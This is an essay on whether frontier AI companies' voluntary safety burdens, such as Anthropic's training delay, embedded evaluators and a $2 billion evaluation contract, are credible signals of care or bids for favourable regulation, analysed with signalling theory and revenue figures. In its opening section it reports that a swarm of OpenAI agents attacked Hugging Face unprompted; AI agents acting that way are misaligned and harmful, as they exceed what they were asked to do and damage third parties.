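# Self-imposed burdens on leading AI firms: credible signals, cheap gestures or bids for favourable regulation

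## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Leading artificial intelligence companies sometimes accept self-imposed burdens, which are costs, delays or restrictions that no law requires. They give outside assessors access to their work, postpone the training of a new model, turn customers away or keep a finished model off the market. Some observers see these burdens as evidence that a company fears what its products could do. Others see them as gestures that a rich company hardly notices, or as groundwork for regulation that would burden its competitors more. Legislators, officials and investors have to choose among these views whenever a company cites its own restraint as a reason to trust it or to adopt the law it proposes.

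### The argument over pacing

The disagreement came to a head in the autumn of 2026, over Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The frontier means the most capable AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Amodei used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He argued for it because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of agents at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle, and he wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China.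 He said Anthropic would immediately admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

Several competitors publicly agreed with him, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay.

Others were scathing. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, replied "go ahead" within a day. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. If they do not, he wrote, the public will know that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture. The American Conservative titled its criticism *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Global Times' *GT Economic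 Investigates*, from Chinese state media, quoted an analyst with a similar criticism, who saw front-runners turning a short-term lead into lasting barriers.

On November 30 Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law requiring frontier developers to accept risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also said Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data, before later stages shape how it behaves. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei recommended that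 everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race.

The 14 days are a self-imposed burden, whereas the 60 to 90 days are a request for a rule that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals. Much of the commentary conflates the two.

None of the accusations was new. In June, when Amodei asked for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) already predicted that critics would say Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

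### A sincere signal

On the most favourable reading, a self-imposed burden is a signal, meaning an action that lets outsiders learn something about a company that they cannot observe directly. Economists call this hidden trait the company's type. The types that matter here are the careful firm, which values safety for its own sake, and the opportunistic firm, which values only the reward for appearing to value safety.

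Public statements alone don't distinguish sincere firms from opportunistic ones. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in the week of Amodei's first essay that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling". Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Wang may well mean it, but an opportunistic firm could publish the same sentence without giving anything up.

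A product warranty shows how an action can be good evidence about a firm. Suppose two makers sell washing machines that look alike, and either could charge $40 more by including a five-year warranty. A repair costs $200. Within five years, 5% of the first maker's machines break down, compared with half of the second maker's. The warranty therefore costs the first maker an average of $10 a machine and the second $100. Only the first gains by offering it, so a shopper who knows nothing about motors can still infer that the machine with the warranty is more reliable. A "built to last" sticker costs either maker only a few cents, so it is almost no evidence of quality. The warranty is a credible signal, meaning an action that is worth taking for a careful firm but not for an opportunistic one.

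The best-known defence of the AI companies' sincerity relies on biography and hardly at all on the companies' self-imposed burdens. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* traces Amodei's worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a debate in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence ten months before he started OpenAI. Academics with no company to promote share the fear, as do people who risked money to voice it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity.

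This is good evidence that nobody made up the fear to sell shares, but much weaker evidence about how a company with thousands of employees and public shareholders will behave when caution gets expensive. Kokotajlo's sacrifice signals his own type, not that of the employer he left.

### A cheap gesture

Sceptics argue that a self-imposed burden does the firm almost no harm, or that the firm would have done much the same for ordinary business reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece by a software developer, applies this argument to Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see when it begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products that earn money, and put Claude Opus 5.5 on sale ten days after the first pacing essay. The author thinks the delay is real, because Anthropic also disclosed it in its stock-market prospectus,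 where a false statement carries legal risk. But the author objects that the delay is small and that Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

Sacks argued instead that giving up some power for reliability is "simply good business", because a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. If he is right, the initial cost of a burden overstates the firm's loss, because the firm recovers part of it through fewer lawsuits and happier customers. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Both men could be describing the same decision, with Amodei counting only what the company gives up and Sacks also counting what it gets in return.

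Much of the popular case for this reading rests on timing, which is poor evidence. The first essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing, as Global Times pointed out, and the second came eleven days after the shares began trading. But a company that releases several models and lists its shares in the same autumn has few weeks without major news in which to publish anything. Tech Trenches lists the full sequence of warnings, launches and financing, but admits it cannot prove that anyone planned it.

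### A bid for favourable rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they regulate, or some firms in it, against the public interest. In the familiar case, an incumbent asks for licensing. For example, in a town where anyone may cut hair, the owner of the largest salon might ask the council to require a $10,000 annual licence in the name of hygiene. If she takes in $500,000 a year, the licence costs her 2% of her revenue. A newcomer who would take in $50,000 would lose 20% and probably never open. Even after paying for the licence, the salon owner may gain overall, because she keeps customers the newcomer would have attracted.

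Economists call her method raising rivals' costs, which means profiting from a measure because it burdens competitors more than oneself. This is not quite the same as capture, because the licence may also make the town's salons cleaner. If they were filthy before, the licence could be worth having even though it protects the woman who asked for it from competition.

The American Conservative applies this argument to AI, saying that strict regulation would impose burdens only well-funded, established companies could meet, and that models anyone can download and run might be the real target. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would carry the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. Neither piece estimates how much less money such a laboratory would have. Amodei's outline would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which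 would spare the smallest firms but leaves open what would happen to those just behind the leaders.

### How the readings fit together

These explanations can be combined, and several of the sharper critics hold more than one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He also believes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative grants that Amodei has "some benevolent intentions" but calls his plan a cartel. It cites the story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which preachers support a ban on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction and illegal sellers support it because it closes their legal competition. The story usually involves two groups, but in the AI industry the same person may have both motives.

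A bill can address a real danger and also give some companies a commercial advantage. Altman gave an early example in 2015, before he had an AI company to protect, when he said that ideally "regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Astral Codex Ten reproduces the remarks as proof of his early sincerity, but they also show him hoping for a rule that favours some developers over others. People who think of themselves as the good guys will want such a rule without noticing any conflict of interest.

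A firm can also be sincere and still do too little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants far more caution than Amodei offers. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real near-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into a choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. That seems to be roughly what outsiders know. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers Amodei mostly honest and adds that having to satisfy investors does not stop him from caring about other things.

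The readings conflict at one point, because a burden too small to notice cannot also be large enough to prove something. But a company carries several burdens at once, some of which may be trivial and others heavy.

### Intention, cost and competition

The dispute would be shorter if people separated the questions of what the firm intends, what the burden costs it, and how the resulting rule would affect competition.

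Knowing a firm's intention does not answer the other two questions. A careful firm may choose a light burden because it is also trying to survive, and an opportunistic firm may accept a heavy one if it expects a larger gain. Astral Codex Ten presents strong evidence on motive and argues that a plot to capture regulation would be stupid. It overreaches when it concludes from these points that the story about regulatory capture is plainly false. The history refutes the claim that safety is a pretext, but a sincere person can still draft a law that keeps newcomers out.

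A burden can also be costly to the firm that proposes it and still reduce competition. The salon owner, for example, really does pay the $10,000. But a rule that reduces competition may still be worth having. Safety testing of medicines costs a small manufacturer more per pill than a large one, and few people would abolish it for that reason.

Sacks's challenge treats all three questions as one. He wrote that the two leaders would earn goodwill by slowing down on their own and expose their motive by refusing. But a careful firm might refuse because it expects that less careful rivals would overtake it and the world would be no safer. An opportunistic firm might accept, enjoy the goodwill and then write a self-serving bill. Sacks does have a point about the size of the burden. Companies that lead the field and describe a danger in these terms could take on a good deal more than they do now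 before any law requires it. Amodei's answer, which thezvi quotes, is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". That is a fair argument for a law, but it hardly justifies doing little until one passes.

For many decisions, intention is the least useful of the three. It is the hardest to observe, and a legislator considering a bill needs to know what the bill would do, regardless of who suggested it.

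### The order of the tests

Anyone who has to judge a particular burden can put four questions to it, and the order saves work.

1. **Does the cost separate the types?** Would an opportunistic firm in the same position have done the same? This comes first because size alone proves nothing. A burden of $1 billion is uninformative if the reputation it buys is worth $2 billion to any firm, careful or not.

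2. **How large is it in money, in time and in lost sales?** Money needs comparing with revenue. A delay needs comparing with the firm's lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. Lost sales count only after subtracting what the firm gets back. The point of all three comparisons is to find out whether the firm can absorb the burden, that is, bear it without losing position, customers or a noticeable share of profit.

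3. **Can outsiders check it, and can the firm drop it?** On the day of Amodei's second essay OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to say the same. According to Tech Trenches, the declaration contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Nobody could tell whether OpenAI had broken it. A large sacrifice that the firm can end quietly next month deserves a discount as well.

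4. **Who would pay if it became law?** This question concerns the rule, not the firm's character, so good marks on the other three do not answer it. A careful company can propose a bad law, and an opportunistic one can propose a good one. What matters is the same requirement as a share of the leader's budget and as a share of the budget of the company trying to catch up.

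## When a cost tells a careful firm from an opportunistic one

Economists first worked out how a cost can reveal a hidden trait by studying hiring. An employer usually can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can solve this problem even if it teaches nothing useful.

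In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value for the employer and able workers produce 2. Education changes neither figure, but y units of it cost a less able worker y in money, time and effort, and an able worker only y/2. The employer guesses that anyone with at least a certain amount of education is able, so it pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

Suppose the employer requires 1.5 units of education and pays 1 more to workers who have it. An able worker gets the education because it costs only 0.75, whereas a less able worker would have to spend 1.5 and so doesn't get it. The employer's guess about each worker then proves right, so it has no reason to change the rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units also works. Below 1, both kinds of worker get the education, and above 2 nobody does.

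If education cost able and less able workers the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Even a difference in cost may not be enough, because the requirement also has to be the right size. Spence points out that if schools sold education only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would not keep out the less able and three would be too expensive for the able. AI firms often have similarly limited options. A company either releases a model this month or holds it back, and it can't adjust the sacrifice to the size that would distinguish a careful firm from an opportunistic one.

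In Spence's model, employers also learn how good their workers are some time after hiring them. People watching AI firms get much less of this feedback, because a careless developer may go years without a visible accident. A mistaken belief about what a burden shows about a firm can therefore last a long time.

### The separating condition

An AI firm is in the position of the job applicant. Customers, recruits, investors and officials want to know whether it is careful, and their trust is worth money. Customers may pay more, good researchers may join, and regulators may go easier on a firm that practises overcompliance (doing more than the law now requires). Suppose this trust is worth $100 million to any firm that wins it, careful or opportunistic. Suppose also that the safety produced by the burden is worth $40 million to the careful firm and nothing to the opportunistic one.

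If the burden costs k million dollars, the careful firm's net cost is k − 40 and the opportunistic firm's is k. The burden separates the types when the reward exceeds the careful firm's net cost and falls short of the opportunistic firm's:

k − 40 < 100 < k, or 100 < k < 140

If the burden costs $120 million, for example, the careful firm accepts it because it pays a net $80 million for trust worth $100 million. The opportunistic firm refuses because it would pay the full $120 million for the same trust. Observers can then tell the firms apart, which economists call separation. At $80 million both firms accept, and at $150 million both refuse, so observers learn nothing from their choices. Economists call this pooling.

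The range is $40 million wide because the careful firm values safety at $40 million. If it valued safety at only $5 million, only burdens between $100 million and $105 million would separate it from the opportunist. It would need luck to find one in that range, so firms with mild safety concerns are hard to identify by the burdens they accept.

If observers know what trust is worth, a bigger sacrifice is no better as evidence within the range that separates careful firms from opportunistic ones. Spence noticed that a tougher educational requirement uses up more effort without improving the sorting, and in the same way a burden of $135 million is no better evidence than one of $105 million. In practice, though, observers have only a rough idea of what trust is worth. If it could be worth anything from $90 million to $130 million, an opportunist might accept a burden of $105 million but would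 not accept one of $135 million.

Suppose the firm is a leader that can absorb half of any burden, perhaps because it has idle staff and computers that can take over some of the work. A burden with a headline cost of $120 million then really costs it $60 million. Since this is less than $100 million, an opportunistic leader accepts the burden, as does a careful one. Observers therefore can't tell the two apart, though they could have if the leader bore the full cost. To separate them, the leader's real cost must fall between $100 million and $140 million, so the headline cost must be between $200 million and $280 million.

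A leader may also gain more from trust than other firms do, because it has more sales and political standing to protect. That would raise the range further.

The calculation so far assumes that both types of firm gain equally from being trusted. Telling them apart becomes harder if the opportunistic firm gains more. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that spending money upfront is a poor way to do this, because an aggressive state, which can exploit the trust later, has more to gain from appearing peaceful than a peaceful state does. Firms might reason the same way. Suppose trust is worth $100 million to a careful firm and $160 million to an opportunistic one, which plans to use the lighter supervision to cut corners. A burden would have to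 cost more than $160 million to deter the opportunistic firm, but the careful firm would not accept one that expensive, so no burden of this kind can separate them.

Even when separation works, it can leave both types of firm worse off. Suppose half of all firms are careful and observers trust each firm in proportion to the chance that it is careful. If no firm took on any burdens, each would enjoy trust worth $50 million. With separation, the careful firm gains the full $100 million in trust and safety it values at $40 million, but the burdens cost it more than $100 million, so it keeps less than $40 million. The opportunistic firm gets nothing, so both do worse than they would without burdens. Spence found the same possibility in the job market, where able workers can end up worse off than if nobody had used education to prove their ability. A careful firm may decline an expensive gesture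 for this reason.

Spence also describes a case in which a requirement reveals nothing because everyone meets it. If employers assume that anyone without a diploma is less able, all workers may get one to avoid looking bad, and employers then can't use diplomas to tell who is more able. Publishing a safety policy may have become like this among frontier developers, since a company without one would attract suspicion and having one hardly sets a company apart.

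### An inspection that only the careless fear

A burden can be informative even if it costs a careful firm little. Suppose a firm can invite outside inspectors into its offices. A careful firm would lose $5 million in staff time, while an opportunistic firm would lose $150 million because the inspectors would probably expose how it works. If trust is still worth $100 million, the careful firm accepts inspection and the opportunistic firm refuses, so outsiders can tell them apart. The careful firm keeps $95 million of the reward.

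Most of the $150 million comes from the chance of exposure. Suppose the opportunist would lose $290 million if the inspectors caught it, including the value of lost trust, and they have an even chance of catching it. Its expected loss is $145 million, plus the same $5 million of staff time. If the inspectors had only a one-in-ten chance, its expected cost would be $34 million and it would willingly let them in. The inspection separates the two types of firm only if the chance of discovery is above roughly one in three. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could be informative in this way if they are likely to find what a careless firm would want to hide and are free to report it.

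*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the term beneficence signalling for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology and working methods are good for society. These include agreeing to an audit and anything else the company visibly does. A signal's value depends on how hard it is to fake. Rosenstock gives the example of gazelles that leap high when they see a predator, which shows that they would be hard to catch because a slow gazelle can't leap like that. By contrast, some poisonous frogs warn off predators with bright colours, which harmless frogs have also evolved.

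The leap uses energy, but a gazelle needs strength and speed to escape predators anyway, so Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two descriptions of the same thing. Saying that a slow gazelle can't fake the leap is the same as saying that the cost of faking it is too high. The inspection works similarly. A careful firm already has years of well-kept safety records to show a visitor, which an opportunistic firm can't easily produce.

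However, an inspection reveals a firm's conduct, not its motives. An opportunistic firm that kept excellent records only for the reward would pass, while a sincere but disorganised one might fail. Legislators may not mind, since good conduct for selfish reasons protects the public about as well as sincere good conduct, at least while the reward lasts.

### What biologists got wrong about waste

Much of the commentary on AI companies assumes that a sacrifice is credible only if it harms the company making it. Biologists spent decades arguing over the same idea. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain why peacocks grow enormous tails, which seem to endanger them. He argued that the tail is convincing because it is a burden, so a male that survives with one must be in excellent condition. If the ornament were less of a burden, males in poor condition could grow it too,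 and females would eventually ignore it. He later added that the wastefulness of such signals keeps them honest.

The proposal was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. In the model, a male chooses how much to display, and extra display reduces a weak male's prospects more than a strong male's. Strong males therefore display more, and females can trust display as a sign of strength. Biologists widely accepted Grafen's conclusion, and the handicap principle entered the textbooks.

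But Grafen's model relies on the difference in cost between weak and strong males, and doesn't require any male to waste anything. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, conclude that biologists misread the model for almost thirty years. Each male invests the amount that serves him best, given his condition, which makes honest display efficient. Thomas Getty had already objected that strong males resemble efficient producers more than athletes who carry extra weight. Michael Lachmann and colleagues had shown that honest signallers may bear very little cost, provided that dishonest ones would bear a lot. According to Penn and Számadó, later theory confirmed that the costs honest signallers actually bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. A difference in benefits can also keep signals honest.

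Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) develop the alternative in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. A trade-off here is what a signaller must give up to get a little more of the benefit, and honesty depends on good and poor signallers facing different trade-offs. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment that tested the rival accounts with human participants and reached the conclusion stated in its title. The researchers had expected that people would be unable to tell the types of sender apart if both faced the same trade-offs.

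So for AI firms too, the size of a sacrifice proves little by itself. The correction also weakens David Sacks's remark that reliability is "simply good business". A burden that eventually becomes profitable can still distinguish careful firms from opportunistic ones if it is profitable only for firms that take safety seriously. If every firm would profit from it, they will all take it on, and Sacks is right that it proves nothing. Spence made the same observation about education, which may stop working as a signal if it makes workers so productive that all of them want it.

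A signal can also be partly honest, keeping some value even though some cheats get through. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, ran computer simulations of a standard biological model in which both this kind of signalling and handicap signalling were possible. The partly honest kind was far more likely to evolve.

The leader's $120 million burden, which really costs it $60 million, shows how this could happen. Both types accept it if observers respond with full trust. But suppose observers know that half of all leaders are careful, and adjust their trust to how many opportunists take part. If every opportunistic leader accepted the burden, trust would be worth only $50 million, less than the $60 million cost. If none did, trust would be worth $100 million and they would all want to accept. Trust is worth exactly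 what the burden costs when two out of three opportunistic leaders accept it. Among six leaders, three careful ones and two opportunists would then accept, so seeing a leader accept would be weak evidence that it was careful, raising an observer's confidence from 50% to 60%.

### Wealth looks like concern

A company may bear a burden easily because it cares about the result or because it is rich, and a legislator who wants to know whether it is careful can't tell the two apart from outside. A peahen judging whether a male is strong doesn't have this problem, because a display that is easy for strong males is the evidence she needs.

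In the worked example in the table, a smaller firm bears the full cost of a burden and a leading firm bears half. Trust is worth $100 million to each firm, and careful firms again value the safety at $40 million.

| Firm | Net cost of a $120 million burden | Response | Net cost of a $240 million burden | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, careful | $80 million | Accepts | $200 million | Refuses |
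| Smaller, opportunistic | $120 million | Refuses | $240 million | Refuses |
| Leading, careful | $20 million | Accepts | $80 million | Accepts |
| Leading, opportunistic | $60 million | Accepts | $120 million | Refuses |

A burden of $120 million separates the careful smaller firm from the opportunistic one, but the opportunistic leader also accepts it and passes as careful. At $240 million only the careful leader accepts, so the careful smaller firm looks just like the opportunists. Anyone who holds every company to the same burden will therefore misjudge at least one of the four. The range that works for smaller firms ends at $140 million, and the range for leaders begins at $200 million.

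Wealth could also make inspections a weaker signal. If it halved what exposure costs an opportunistic leader, from $150 million to $75 million, the leader would accept inspections to get the $100 million reward. But a scandal usually costs a large company more, since it has more customers and a higher share price to lose. A burden whose cost grows with the firm's size is therefore better evidence about a leader than a fixed cost it can easily afford.

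### When the best firms stay silent

In the table, every refusal counts as a bad sign once the burden is the right size, but the best candidate sometimes has good reason to send no signal. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) calls this countersignalling. For instance, people of average education may take care over their handwriting while the highly educated scribble.

The main example is a job interview with three types of applicant, worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer. The medium and high types got good grades at school and the low type did not. Lying about grades would cost the low type at least 300, so only the medium and high types can afford to mention good grades. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises every high type, criticises every low type, and is equally likely to praise or criticise a medium type.

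Suppose the employer believes that only medium types mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions hers gets 700. If she says nothing, the employer will take her for a high type after a good reference and a low type after a bad one, which averages 650, so she does better by mentioning them. A high applicant who mentions her grades also gets 700, because the employer takes her for a medium type. If she says nothing, she gets 900 because her boss will praise her, so her silence shows that she isn't worried about the reference.

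In an experiment, Feltovich and colleagues had people play two games that were identical except that one included extra, imperfect information about each player's type. Play began almost the same way in both, but by the end, high types often countersignalled in the game with extra information and almost never in the other.

An AI company with an excellent reputation could use this argument to explain why it takes on fewer visible burdens than its rivals. The absence of a burden is weak evidence of carelessness when plenty of independent information suggests the company is careful, but the argument holds only if that information is fairly accurate. Feltovich and colleagues show that their result still holds if the boss misjudges a quarter of the high and low types. The high applicant's expected pay from silence then falls to 712.5, barely above the 700 she would get by mentioning her grades.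 By the same arithmetic, if the boss misjudged 28% of them, she would do better to speak. Outsiders probably know much less about how an AI laboratory works than a boss knows about a former employee, so a firm that relies on its reputation is asking them to take a lot on trust. Its silence also looks the same as that of a firm that doesn't care, and observers can distinguish the two only by using the independent information.

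Countersignalling also means that making a signal easier to send does not always lead to more signalling. When good grades are hard to earn, people of medium ability may give up on them, which gives people of high ability a reason to mention theirs again. Similarly, the most careful AI company may not bother with a safety commitment so easy that every middling company makes it, but it might make a more demanding one.

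### Four ways to pay

Most of the burdens so far have been one-time costs that the firm bears at the start. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costly signals into four types by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions. The theory concerns countries that threaten each other, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has applied all four types to AI.

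**Sinking costs** means spending money now that can't be recovered, as when an AI company builds an expensive facility for testing its models. The expense doesn't change what the company will want to do next year, so it is evidence that the company is careful only if an opportunistic one wouldn't have paid it.

**Instalment costs** fall due in the future whatever the sender does. CSET's examples include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for how data centres use their AI chips. Quek separates these from sunk costs because the sender may be able to stop paying. In Quek's example, a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

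**Tying hands** means arranging to be penalised for breaking a promise. A company that publicly commits to testing every model before release will be embarrassed, and may lose customers, if it is caught skipping a test. It faces no penalty if it keeps its word.

**Reducible costs** are upfront payments that the sender of a signal can recover by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but they reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight. CSET's AI example is investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine. A firm could recover that spending later if it uses the knowledge to find and fix faults.

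Money in escrow, which Patell and Guest consider for governments, is a clearer example of reducible costs. An AI company might deposit $150 million with a trustee for a year and forfeit it if it broke a stated safety promise. At 5% interest, a company that keeps the promise gives up $7.5 million, while one that breaks it loses the whole deposit. As with the inspection, nearly all of the cost falls on the dishonest firm.

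An opportunist might still make the deposit and then behave well to get it back. Observers would not have learned that it was an opportunist, but they would have got the conduct they wanted. Costs that depend on later behaviour have this advantage over sunk costs, which can reveal what a firm is like but can't change what it does.

Quek tested how people react to the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that a country had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that sending the threat involved one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

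| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Scores fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. This may be because a small sacrifice draws attention to the larger one the sender could have made. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable when the cost was low. Instalment costs had the least effect, and even a high one was not significantly more convincing than no cost.

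These scores measure what participants believed about imaginary countries, not whether those beliefs were justified. Still, the pattern suggests that a rich company may struggle to earn trust through a string of small sacrifices, and that a modest deposit might do more for its credibility than a modest donation.

All four mechanisms weaken if circumstances change. Patell and Guest describe two such changes between states, and both can also happen with companies. The first is a shift in power. A $150 million deposit may restrain a company today, but it would no longer do so if the company's next model made breaking the promise worth $1 billion. The second is a change of type. A sender's character is usually fixed in economic models, but companies replace their chief executives and acquire new owners. A company's past sacrifices are evidence about the people in charge at the time, so observers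 have to judge how much influence those people still have.

### What talk is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and brings no penalty if it turns out to be false. Such a statement can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two friends trying to meet, for example, have no reason to lie about where they are. But a company that benefits from seeming careful would make the same statement whether or not it was true.

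Rosenstock argues that a company's ethical principles can't signal ethical intent by themselves, because they would do so only if companies with such principles reliably behaved ethically. The people who write the principles may be sincere, but the principles may still reveal nothing about the company if its incentives conflict with them. Companies can also mislead without lying, for example by advertising a good score on one test and omitting a poor score on a related one. Readers who assume the company has told them everything relevant will then draw the wrong conclusion.

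People do give cheap talk some weight, however. In Quek's experiment on sunk costs, 54% of those who read about a threat that cost nothing found it credible. A promise that starts as cheap talk can also come to tie a firm's hands, if somebody can detect a breach and is willing to punish it. OpenAI's declaration on superintelligence does not yet tie its hands, because nobody could detect a breach.

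Old statements can be better evidence than new ones. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which a person cannot, and he notes that people cannot alter their past record. For this reason, the worries Amodei expressed in 2013 are better evidence than the same worries in a 2026 essay, which came after investors, officials and recruits had begun to reward companies for expressing them.

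That reward gradually makes the evidence less reliable. Rosenstock relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. British officials in colonial India are said to have paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Firms can game safety burdens too. An inspection that would cost an opportunistic firm $150 million today may cost it much less once it learns which inspectors are lenient and which records they ask to see. When the cost falls below $100 million, the opportunistic firm will also invite inspectors in.

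## Setting money costs against revenue

A company's ability to absorb a cost is usually judged against its revenue, but the result depends on whether the cost rises with sales. An audit, a compliance department or an annual safety report takes about the same work however much the company sells, so these fixed costs take a smaller share of revenue as a firm grows. The cost of a filter that checks every question customers put to an AI model rises with the number of questions, so it takes roughly the same share of revenue whatever the firm's size.

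Liability, the duty to compensate people whom a product injures, grows with harm. Suppose every $1 billion of AI sales brings a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. A company selling $68 billion a year would face an expected bill of $136 million, and one selling $500 million would face $1 million. Both bills are 0.2% of revenue. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If the smaller one has only $300 million, the accident would bankrupt it, and its expected payment falls to $150,000, or 0.03% of revenue. Liability can therefore take a larger share of a leader's revenue than of a small rival's, unless the law requires both to insure. Fixed costs take a smaller share of the leader's revenue, so they are the easiest for it to absorb.

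### The evaluator contract

In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to independent evaluation of frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to expose their faults. Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year if spread evenly.

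Anthropic's revenue for the three months to the end of September was $16.96 billion, according to its share prospectus as amended on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, and the contract would take about 0.3% of it. The contract takes 0.6% of the company's actual revenue over the previous twelve months, which was about $35 billion. A firm with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 40% of it on the same contract.

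A year earlier the contract would have been a much heavier burden for Anthropic too. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, equivalent to $5.5 billion a year, and $200 million would have been 3.6% of that. Revenue growth alone has since reduced the share to a twelfth of that level.

When a company's profits are thin, comparing a payment with revenue understates the burden. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, and a quarterly payment of $50 million would have taken 5% of it. The company returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, links to a jump in costs. Even so, Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion by the end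 of June and still held about $131 billion of it. The whole five-year commitment is less than 1% of that reserve.

The 40% figure for the smaller firm probably overstates its problem, because the firm might need a smaller contract. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has only six people inside Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. If a small developer hired six evaluators at an assumed $500,000 each, it would pay $3 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue. It could afford that, but the share is still twice what Anthropic pays for a far larger programme. To match Anthropic's 0.3%, the small developer would have to find evaluators for $1.5 million. It can't shrink the work in proportion to its sales, because testing whether a model could help someone build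 a weapon takes much the same effort however many users the model has.

Who funds the evaluators also affects how heavy the burden is. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, which raises questions about independence, but it believes the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If companies paid into a pool in proportion to their sales, a small developer would pay the same share of its revenue as the leader. An equal fee for every member would again be a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue.

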